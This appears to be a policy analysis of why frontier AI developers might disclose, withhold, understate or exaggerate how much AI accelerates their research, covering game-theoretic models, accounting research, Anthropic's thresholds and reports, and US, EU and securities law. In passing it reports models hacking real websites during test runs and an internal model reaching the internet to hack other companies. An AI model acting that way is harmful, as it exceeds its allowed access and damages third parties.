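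Announcing progress can also help developers agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models AI companies that can either race or keep a slower pace to reduce the risk of disaster. If one secretly races, its rival finds out only after a delay. With a slower pace of half full speed and a six-month delay, the cheat gains a three-month lead, which it keeps even if its rival then starts racing too.

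Cheating is more tempting the longer it takes to provoke a response. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy a model, because cheating would then provoke a response quickly. A speedup figure could reveal such progress, since research accelerates before the resulting models reach the public. But firms have to commit in advance to keep reporting, whatever the figures show. METR's autumn assessment was a single exercise at one company, and OpenAI's first agreements with its evaluators did not cover research speedups.

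### The Navier–Stokes rumour

Even a rumour of someone else's progress can prompt a developer to act. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The company responded by trying a new internal model on all the open problems in the set and a few others, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

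Nearly 100 AI agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a solution on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The rumour had exaggerated the original breakthrough. OpenAI later connected it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem, but not Navier–Stokes. An inaccurate claim that OpenAI had not verified therefore helped prompt a successful effort.

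OpenAI could try the problem without being confident of success because the attempt was cheap for a company of its size. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) puts the computing cost at millions of dollars and quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, as saying "We didn't expect it to solve any". If competing for a prize worth 100 costs 1 instead of 30, even a 2% chance of winning justifies entering. A leader can then deter rivals only if they have almost no chance of winning.

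OpenAI cites both the rumour and a jump in the performance of its new model, which it had been training since August 28, as reasons for the effort. It might therefore have tried these problems soon even without the rumour.

Buckmaster's account differs from OpenAI's. He alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and that the team turned to external forces on the fluid after learning of the pair's work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying it was eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent its first prompt after information about that work reached the company. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was released. The company considers it unlikely, but possible, that its models had learned something from anonymised records of the pair's sessions with its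 products.

On either account, OpenAI reacted within days. If Buckmaster is right, a hint about which approach to take helped OpenAI more than news of the success alone. That would give developers a stronger reason to redact their methods than to hide a headline speedup figure. But automating research takes months of investment, so a rumour about a speedup would probably take effect more slowly than one about a mathematical proof.

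### Attracting money, staff and chips

A developer may announce progress even if it expects rivals to speed up, for example because it needs to attract investors. Gill describes a 1983 model by Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter in which a firm needs outside capital but investors cannot see how much it knows. The firm discloses knowledge to show them that its research is promising. This also helps its competitors, so the firm gives up part of its lead to raise money on better terms.

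Suppose a developer needs to raise 20 and will be worth 100 once it has the money, but investors will value it at only 50 if it stays silent. It then has to sell 40% of its shares, leaving its existing owners with a stake worth 60. If it discloses its progress, its rivals' response lowers its value to 90, but investors will value it at that full amount. It then has to sell only 22% of its shares, and the owners' stake is worth 70.

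With these valuations, disclosure benefits the owners whenever the harm from rivals is less than the amount the developer is raising. A developer raising only 5 would not disclose if the harm from rivals were 10.

The announcement may also affect how easily rivals can raise money. If it shows that any strong model can speed up research, investors may become more willing to fund competitors too. If the speedup depends on something only the announcing developer has, investors may move their money to that developer.

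The need for capital can also encourage exaggeration. *Caught up in the AI rat race* compares companies' rankings by reported AI investment with their rankings by actual AI investment. Pressure from technologically advanced peers led companies to overstate their investment, particularly if they stood to gain more from the capital market. A verified speedup would be harder to inflate, but a developer raising money could still choose the most flattering measure of it.

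A developer can show large investors its evidence in confidence, but it can't do this with every potential recruit. Many of the best candidates work for rivals, so a speedup figure meant to attract them will reach those rivals too. A researcher might prefer to work where AI lets her test more ideas, but she might also worry that a company with very capable AI will soon need fewer researchers. If she moves, her old employer loses her work and perhaps some of its secrets. For recruiting, a developer has reason to publish its speedup figure and examples of what its staff can now do, but little reason to publish its methods.

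Chip suppliers and cloud companies are easier to persuade in private, because there are few of them and they already negotiate under confidentiality agreements. If chips are scarce, a supplier may favour a customer whose research is accelerating, since that customer is likely to place larger orders later. A public announcement could make chips harder to get, because rivals that wanted to match the speedup would try to buy more too.

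## Political costs and the incentive to understate acceleration

A developer that announces its progress to attract investors also gives governments a reason to intervene. Political costs are the losses a company may suffer if a figure it reports leads to regulation, taxation or hostile public attention. A developer that expects these costs to be large has a reason to make its research look slower than it is.

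### The political cost hypothesis

In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (1978), Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman argued that politicians can point to high profits as evidence of a monopoly, and that large companies attract the most attention. They therefore predicted that large companies would prefer accounting methods that lower their reported profits.

Watts and Zimmerman tested this with letters companies had sent to the American accounting standard-setter about a proposal to adjust accounts for inflation. Among companies whose reported profits the proposal would have lowered, the larger ones were more likely to support it, even though managers would not normally welcome a rule that made their profits look smaller.

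The political cost hypothesis holds only if the audience takes the reported figure more or less at face value. Watts and Zimmerman thought voters would, because one vote rarely changes an election and voters therefore gain almost nothing by studying company accounts. A speedup figure such as "twice as fast" is also likely to be taken at face value, because it is easy to quote and few voters will ask which years it is being compared with.

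Size is a poor measure of political exposure, since large companies also differ from small ones in their industries, taxes and sources of finance. Later researchers looked for moments when political pressure on particular companies suddenly rose.

### Import relief and the Gulf crisis

American companies can ask the government for protection from imports. The US International Trade Commission then investigates whether imports have harmed them, and low profits help their case. In *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, Jennifer Jones (1991) studied 23 companies from five industries under investigation.

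She looked at accruals, the part of profit that does not come from cash received or paid in the period. A company that writes down the value of unsold stock, for example, lowers its profit without spending anything. Managers have some freedom over these entries, so Jones estimated what each company's accruals would normally be:

accruals = *a* + *b*₁ × change in sales + *b*₂ × plant and equipment + unexplained part

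Jones divided every term by the company's assets at the start of the year and estimated *a*, *b*₁ and *b*₂ from earlier years. If the formula predicted accruals of −$30 million and the company reported −$40 million, the unexplained part would be −$10 million. She found that this part was significantly negative in the year the commission completed its investigation, which is consistent with managers pushing profits down.

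In *Political Costs and Earnings Management of Oil Companies during the 1990 Persian Gulf Crisis* (1998), Jerry Han and Shiing-wu Wang studied companies that had reason to understate their profits. Crude oil prices roughly doubled within about two months of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and the public suspected oil companies of profiteering. Han and Wang found that companies expecting to profit from the crisis used accruals to lower their reported quarterly earnings during it.

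The main objection to both studies is that unexplained accruals can have causes other than manipulation. A steelmaker losing customers to imports may have good reason to write down its inventory, and a sudden change in the oil price disrupts normal inventory accounting. Patricia Dechow, Richard Sloan and Amy Sweeney showed in 1995 that models like Jones's indicate manipulation too often among companies with extreme performance. The companies in both studies could fall into that group.

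Motives are also hard to separate. Managers in a bad year sometimes take every possible loss at once so that the next year looks better, which would produce the same negative accruals without any political motive. Neither study shows that the government was fooled. The evidence for the hypothesis is reasonable but not strong, and it is better for the claim that companies try to look less profitable than for the claim that doing so helps them.

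AI developers have more freedom than these companies did. A listed company must publish its profit and have an auditor check it, while a developer can choose its own measure of speedup or publish none.

Developers also face political attention when they disclose bad news. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained that the company had not fully answered earlier questions, such as whether it could affirm that there had been no other incidents. Answering letters takes little effort, but a developer might reasonably expect a high speedup figure to lead to something more burdensome.

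### What a fixed line does to disclosure

Suppose a regulator will restrict a developer only if it expects the developer's speedup to be at least 2, and that speedups are spread evenly from 1 to 2.8. If every developer stays silent, the regulator's best estimate for each of them is 1.9, so it restricts none of them, even though 44% have speedups above 2. No developer gains by disclosing, because those above 2 would be restricted and those below 2 are already unrestricted.

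If the regulator's response grew steadily with its estimate, the developers with the smallest speedups would publish first, and the others would follow in turn. A fixed threshold for restriction removes the incentive to go first, because a developer that already avoids restriction without publishing gains nothing from a lower estimate.

Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study audiences like this one, with only a few possible responses. Full disclosure remains a stable outcome in their model. In the example, if the regulator assumed that any silent developer was at 2.8, every developer below 2 would publish. But outcomes with much less disclosure can also be stable, and the theory does not determine which will occur.

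Developers can sometimes escape restriction even when the average speedup is above the line. If speedups ran from 1 to 3.2, the regulator would estimate a silent developer's speedup at 2.1 and restrict that developer. But suppose developers can prove a ceiling without giving the exact figure, and every developer with a speedup below 2.9 proves only that. The regulator then estimates an average of 1.95 for this group and leaves them alone. It restricts only the other 14% of developers, though 55% exceed the line.

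When the regulator has three possible responses, the outcome can be stranger. Consider an example adapted from Shishkin and colleagues, in which a seller describes a product to a buyer. Speedups are spread evenly between 1 and 3. The regulator does nothing if it estimates the speedup at 1.5 or less, demands regular reports if the estimate is above 1.5 but no higher than 2, and imposes restrictions if it is above 2. Developers consider the reporting requirement half as bad as restrictions. The next table shows the stable outcome that developers would like best.

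| True speedup | Regulator's response |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1.625 | None |
| 1.625 to 2.375 | Regular reports |
| 2.375 to 2.5 | None |
| 2.5 to 3 | Restrictions |

A developer with a speedup of 2.4 escapes completely, while one at 1.7 has to report. The slowest developers average about 1.3, so a few fast ones can join them without raising the group's estimate above 1.5. No company would announce that its speedup was "either below 1.625 or between 2.375 and 2.5", but it could publish a claim that is true of both slow and fast developers, such as that AI writes most of its code.

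Staying silent is much less safe for developers who don't know what speedup would trigger restrictions. If the threshold could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, a slightly lower estimate within that range always makes restriction a little less likely, so developers with low speedups again have a reason to publish. Dividing the restrictions into several smaller steps would help in a similar way, because fewer developers could change their speedup figure without changing the response.

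### Anthropic's own threshold

A developer can also draw a line for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research that it can meet in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

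- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
- The rate is also twice the fastest it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
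- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. A doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to increase 27-fold instead of 3-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, which matches the result of Cotra's formula when algorithms account for half of normal progress.

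A 2024 version of the policy compared progress with the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. The current threshold uses the fastest sustained rate, which will usually be higher than an average, so it is probably harder to cross. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated threshold for AI research among the changes since the previous report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects any leading developer that crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it.

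Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its policy's acceleration threshold, and deciding that it has brings obligations. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk, Anthropic must commission an outside review. If it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead. The policy suggests that earlier thresholds with lighter consequences may be sensible. These would reduce the temptation to stay just below the main threshold.

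### The August 2026 risk report

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which saw a private version that was less certain, calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed that the models in use on July 15, the date the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then.

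If high figures are unwelcome, a company well below 2 would have given a lower ceiling, so a reader as sceptical as Grossman's apple buyers should take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean just under 2. A reader who assumed that any value from 1 to 2 was equally likely would guess 1.5, which by this reasoning is too low.

The strategic reading is that Anthropic chose the wording to stay below its own threshold. The omission made the public version less alarming than the private one, as one would expect if Anthropic wanted to avoid political costs. In February, the survey behind Anthropic's previous risk report had also favoured low answers. If Anthropic had simply been careless, one might expect some of its mistakes to overstate how much AI speeds up research.

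The sentence also has several innocent readings. It answers the question set by the policy, which is whether progress has doubled. According to Brinsa, Anthropic also thought its private estimate of just below 2 was more likely too high than too low. In the public report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, Anthropic wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, so readers had some warning.

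An acceleration of 1.97 does not mean that Anthropic was 98.5% of the way to its threshold, because the threshold also requires automation to account for a substantial part of the change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speedup in 2025, but believed that AI had become a key reason for the faster pace continuing. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

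An honest figure may also be too low because it is out of date. If a company's pace doubles halfway through a 12-month measurement period, the company will measure a speedup of only 1.5 times. The August report described the situation in mid-July, and it relied on models whose development had started even earlier.

Anthropic's treatment of METR is the best evidence against deliberate concealment. The company gave METR the private report and let it publish the figure of 1.97, which Anthropic could have redacted from METR's review. Mowshowitz also points out that the August report revealed a good deal of alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. A company trying to avoid political attention could more easily have left out some of that information than hidden the difference between "less than 2" and "roughly 2".

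Anthropic may not have had much to lose by saying it had crossed the threshold. METR was already conducting an outside review, and the duty to delay would have applied only if Anthropic was clearly ahead. Bad publicity and new calls for regulation were probably the larger risk. Innocent explanations for the wording seem somewhat more likely overall than deliberate understatement, but they don't excuse it. Anthropic could have published "roughly 2, and possibly more" without revealing anything about its methods.

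Outsiders still disagreed about the threshold after METR separately estimated a doubling by October. Cotra thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic made little effort to publicize the crossing, though it did not hide it.

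### When a developer would rather look fast

The oil companies lowered their reported profits to avoid government intervention. The companies in Jones's study lowered theirs to attract it, because low profits made intervention more likely. A developer that wants new rules would similarly have a reason to report a higher speedup, because that would make new rules more likely.

Anthropic has asked for such rules. It wrote in an earlier report, quoted on the website of the American foreign-policy think tank CFR, that effectively slowing development "would likely be a good thing". In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also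 limit how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic can afford a large compliance department more easily than a small competitor, so rules on testing and audits could protect its position even if they cost it money.

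Suppose that publishing a higher speedup raises the chance of a new law from 30% to 50%. If complying with the law would cost the leading developer 40, but the limits on its rivals would be worth 60 to it, publishing the higher speedup gains the developer 4 in expectation. If complying would cost 80, publishing it loses the developer 4.

Sacks's explanation fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Audits have large fixed costs, which burden small companies most. A waiting period between models most slows the company whose models help its research the most, and gives slower rivals time to catch up. But if it slowed every company equally, it could also preserve their existing ranking while Anthropic was near the top.

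Amodei's own explanation is that society needs more time to manage the risks. He acknowledges that his strategy of staying ahead gives Anthropic more influence over safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. He notes that Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors, but in its policy the company says it cannot commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the whole industry. A company would take that position whether it sincerely feared being overtaken by less careful rivals or wanted to restrict its rivals.

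Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* connects disclosure to this campaign. It publishes measures of how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute, and presents them as information the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development. A developer that uses its figures to argue for a policy has a reason to choose striking ones, even if it believes in the policy.

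Investors give developers a more ordinary reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer gains 20 for each extra point of speedup it claims, but loses 15 from restrictions if it claims 2 or more. It can publish a figure up to 0.3 above or below the true speedup by choosing among defensible measures, and its audiences take the figure at face value.

| True speedup | Most profitable claim |
|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | 0.3 above the truth |
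| 1.7 to 2.3 | Just under 2 |
| Above 2.3 | 0.3 above the truth |

A developer with a speedup of 1.8 exaggerates to just under 2, and one with a speedup of 2.2 understates to the same figure. Above 2.3, a developer can't avoid the restrictions, so it exaggerates to impress investors. If speedups are again spread evenly from 1 to 2.8, a third of developers claim just under 2, and nobody claims anything between 2 and 2.6.

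Researchers have looked for this kind of bunching in company profits. David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev (1997) found that unusually few American companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They estimated that 30 to 44% of companies with small losses had managed their accounts to show a profit instead, although later critics attributed much of the pattern to how researchers select and scale the data. There are too few AI developers to ever provide enough figures for such a test, but several of them reporting speedups just below a threshold that mattered would still be worth noticing.

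A developer is therefore most likely to overstate its speedup when it needs to raise money, wants stricter rules or has already crossed the line, and when nobody can check the figure. Anthropic met the first two conditions in 2026. Yet when METR compared the company's public wording in August with its private figures, it found that the wording understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that many outsiders had expected a smaller speedup than METR found, even though people inside the leading companies had been warning loudly for months that research was accelerating.

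## Mandatory and confidential reports to regulators

A government could require developers to report their speedups instead of relying on them to volunteer the figures. California, New York and the European Union have written rules on developers' internal use of AI, but none requires developers to report how much faster it makes their research.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must regularly send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion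 in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Faster research is not a catastrophic risk under this definition. A developer whose research had tripled in speed might mention that this makes such an incident more likely, but the law doesn't require a figure for the speedup.

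A large research speedup could also put some of a developer's strongest models below the threshold of 10^26 operations, and so outside the law. Faster research produces better algorithms, which let a developer train an equally capable model with less computation. A state department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

New York's counterpart, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws now require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. They still differ in how they treat the confidential summaries.

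| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts |
| Speedup figure | Not required | Not required |
| Who else may see the summary | Only staff with a specific need to know | Other government bodies, if the office chooses |
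| What developers may redact from published documents | Trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This rule doesn't apply to the confidential summary, but the developer writes the summary and can decide how much detail to include.

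Both laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption refers to section 1421 of the Act, although the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, but someone who wanted the documents might challenge the exemption in court.

California's legislators considered stricter rules. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of internally used models, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For any company large enough to have to send summaries, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so the threat to its reputation probably matters more than the penalty.

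Each law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer could face a penalty for failing to measure its speedup only if it had promised in its framework to do so, which gives its lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

A report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that these laws leave much uncovered (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). Neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose an incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked other companies.

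New York's rules could expand without a new statute. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, and these could plausibly include a figure for how much AI speeds up research. A developer might object that the Act is about catastrophic risk, not the speed of research.

### The European code and federal proposals

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. Charnock and colleagues' *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* quotes the code's requirement to describe how a model has been used, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". This comes closer to covering research automation than the state laws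 do, but a developer could meet it by listing the tasks without estimating the time saved.

The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in the documents they receive. It allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. However, Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover models that a developer uses internally outside the EU.

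The US has no equivalent federal law. In January 2024 the government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it emergency powers over industry, to collect information privately from developers. According to Fist and colleagues, the government proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

They also describe two bills from 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, much like the state laws. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to covering speedups, because it would require a report on an internal model that had shown, without prompting, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The government would learn what the model could do, but not how much faster the company was working.

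Congress may also override, or pre-empt, the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft that would do so for three years, written by the two members of Congress who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. SB 53 gives way to federal law by its own terms.

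Illinois was the third state to enact a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to remain after the November midterm elections, although the results could lead to a federal standard. If that standard required only another summary of catastrophic risk, reporting a speedup would remain voluntary.

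### How a duty changes what developers volunteer

A law that makes a company publish one item can change what it volunteers about others. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it would reduce the present value of the company's cash flows. His theory covers managers who have both proprietary and nonproprietary information and can prove what they disclose. It explains why they disclose selectively and how new reporting requirements change what they volunteer.

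A duty to publish one fact can lead a developer to volunteer another. Suppose a developer could gain 15 from investors by explaining why its research has sped up, but the explanation would reveal how it divides its compute, which would help rivals and lose it 20. The developer therefore stays silent. If a law then makes it publish the division of compute, it loses the 20 whether or not it explains the speedup, so it gains 15 by publishing the explanation too.

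The same law could make another developer less open. If a developer announces that its algorithms are improving three times as fast, rivals can't tell whether AI or extra chips caused the speedup. Once they know its compute, they can use Cotra's formula to estimate its labour uplift. A developer that wanted to hide its labour uplift would therefore stop announcing the speedup.

*The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn, 2005) likewise finds that what a firm must disclose strongly influences what it volunteers. The effect of a new reporting rule is therefore hard to predict without knowing what each developer already reveals.

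Requiring firms to disclose bad news also makes silence look better. Franke and Simons (2023) study an imperfectly enforced rule that requires disclosure only from firms whose value is below a set level. Low-value firms disclose because they have to, high-value firms disclose voluntarily, and firms in between stay silent. Stricter enforcement improves compliance but reduces voluntary disclosure.

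The earlier example, in which half of developers have a figure and publish it if it is above 41, shows why. Suppose a rule also requires developers with figures below 20 to publish, and they all comply. Outsiders then know that no silent developer has a figure below 20, so the value of silence rises to about 46, and developers with figures between 41 and 46 stop publishing. The public still learns more, because 74% of the developers with a figure now publish it, up from 59%.

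The mere threat of a law can encourage disclosure. In a model by Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), firms disclose just enough to persuade a regulator that no rule is necessary. But each firm would rather let the others disclose, and if too many hold back, the regulator imposes a rule. The threat would have less effect on a developer that wants regulation, as Anthropic says it does.

### What confidentiality solves

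A developer that reports its speedup only to a regulator avoids most of the proprietary cost because its rivals don't see the figure, as with Ding's confidential safety warnings. Investors don't see the figure either, so the report would probably have to be compulsory.

A confidential duty could even lead to more public disclosure. At present, outsiders can't be sure that a silent developer has measured its speedup, but they could be if every developer had to give a regulator a figure. In the earlier example, raising the probability that a developer has a figure from 50% to 99% cuts the value of silence from 41 to 9. Many developers would then do better to publish, unless informing rivals would harm them too much. The law would have to require measurement as well as reporting, or developers could avoid the duty by not measuring.

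Confidentiality doesn't reduce political costs, because the regulator is the audience the developer fears. It also doesn't ensure that the figures are accurate. The California and New York laws require the agencies to review reports of safety incidents, but not to check the internal-use summaries against a developer's records. Embedded evaluators could check them if the agencies lacked the staff.

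Leaks are another problem. Suppose a developer would lose 40 if a figure leaked, and each agency that holds the figure has a 5% chance of leaking it. Reporting to one agency has an expected loss of 2, but if that agency shares the figure with three others, the expected loss rises to about 7. Because New York is free to pass summaries on, developers could therefore write vaguer ones. The risk matters less for old figures, which are of little use to rivals.

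A regulator could instead publish an average for the whole industry, but this hides little when few developers report. If there are only two, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. With more, the change in the average when a new developer joins can reveal the newcomer's figure. If three developers average 2.0 and the average rises to 2.2 when a fourth joins, the newcomer's figure must be 2.8, provided the others' haven't changed. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed with its office, so rivals may know whose figures are in the average.

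An average can also hide that one company is pulling far ahead, which is what the public most needs to know. Three developers at 1.2 and one at 4 have the same average as four developers at 1.9. A regulator could protect individual companies better by publishing a broad range after a delay, but the public would then learn less, and later. Averages that rivals can use to track each other may also raise antitrust problems.

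California's annual reports from 2027 will cover safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports, with the companies' names removed. New York's, which start in 2028, may also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. They could therefore include industry-wide speedup figures if the office ever collects them.

### Three proposals for what to publish

Three groups have proposed ways of dividing information about research automation between the public and governments.

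| Proposal | For the public | For governments or trusted outsiders | What the law should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | A general report on internal models, at least every 90 days | Details of compute, workflows and safeguards | No new duty proposed |
| Fist and colleagues | Capability trends and their causes, compute use, staffing and AI use | Some especially sensitive information | Disclosure about risk management, incidents and intended model behaviour, plus whistleblower protection |
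| Toner and colleagues | General indicators | More detailed and sensitive indicators | No agreement among workshop participants |

Charnock and colleagues are the most worried about a race. They argue that if a developer revealed it had moved a lot of compute to internal use, competitors might feel forced to do the same. They propose that developers publish simplified compute figures, or give the figures only to regulators and evaluators when simplifying isn't possible. Their four highest priorities are the misbehaviour a developer watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training systems that human experts review. A speedup figure is not among these four priorities.

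They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a false claim would remain on record. This argument is more convincing for facts such as whether a safeguard exists than for speedups, because a developer can report the most flattering of several defensible measures of speedup without making a false claim.

Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much more, including how quickly their models are improving and why. They think most leading developers already know the general technical facts, so publishing them would change little. They argue that the public interest in facts about a particular company outweighs commercial sensitivity, although some breakthroughs should stay secret. But they oppose a legal requirement to publish these metrics. Instead, they want employees to press their leaders to publish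 and industry bodies to encourage it.

The plan's weakness is that it gives companies no reason to act against their own interests for the public's benefit. The first developer to publish would inform its rivals and learn nothing in return. This is also hard to reconcile with one of the paper's own criteria for good policy, which is to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The plan is likely to work better for headline figures, which attract investors, than for compute use.

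Toner and colleagues offer options instead of a firm recommendation. Some workshop participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information informally. A strict legal duty to report could give company lawyers more control over what officials hear, and could keep a measure in law after it stopped being useful. The report therefore also suggests informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships.

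New York's approach partly addresses the worry about outdated measures, because an agency can revise its rules faster than legislators can amend a statute. The worry about lawyers is harder to dismiss, but informal sharing has a similar weakness. A company can stop sharing whenever its figures become awkward, and the public would have no way of knowing.

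## What securities law requires a listed developer to say

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Under American securities law, a listed developer that misleads investors can face claims far larger than the penalties in the state AI laws. But the law doesn't require a company to publish everything investors would like to know. A developer that privately estimates its progress acceleration at just under 2 can sometimes withhold the figure, depending on what it has already said and whether it is selling shares.

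### When a company has to speak

The main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements and half-truths. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that silence does not break the rule unless the company has a duty to disclose, and it treated "no comment" as silence. Shareholders had sued Basic because it denied three times that it was discussing a merger. A developer with no duty to disclose can therefore decline to say whether its research has doubled in speed, but it can't deny a doubling that it believes has happened.

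SEC rules require a company's prospectuses and annual reports to describe the main risks of investing in it. They must also describe any trend known to managers that is reasonably likely to have a material effect, good or bad, on revenue or income. A developer whose research had nearly doubled in speed would probably have to discuss the speedup if its managers expected much earlier products or much larger bills for computing power. It could often do so without giving its numerical estimate.

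Between these reports, companies must announce certain events within days, such as a major acquisition or a change of auditor, but a research speedup is not one of them. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has a broader rule requiring companies to announce material news promptly. A company can wait if it can keep the news secret and an announcement would harm its plans. Investors generally can't sue over a breach of the Nasdaq rule.

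A company that knows a material secret must also either disclose it or refrain from trading in its own shares. The same rule applies to staff who know it. A developer might therefore have to publish its estimate before it could raise more money by selling new shares.

### Whether an estimate near 2 is material

These duties cover only material facts. Under *Basic*, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh its probability against the size of its effect on the company.

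Suppose investors see a 25% chance that an acceleration near 2 will continue and think this would add 20% to the developer's value, for an expected gain of 5%. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so 5% would be about $100 billion. A court would probably consider the estimate material even if these guesses were several times too high.

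Anthropic's description of its business also suggests that research speedups matter to its investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the company's plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals, so it could hardly argue that its progress towards this goal doesn't matter to them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. That is more than 50 times its third-quarter revenue, so investors have good reason to care how productively its research uses computation.

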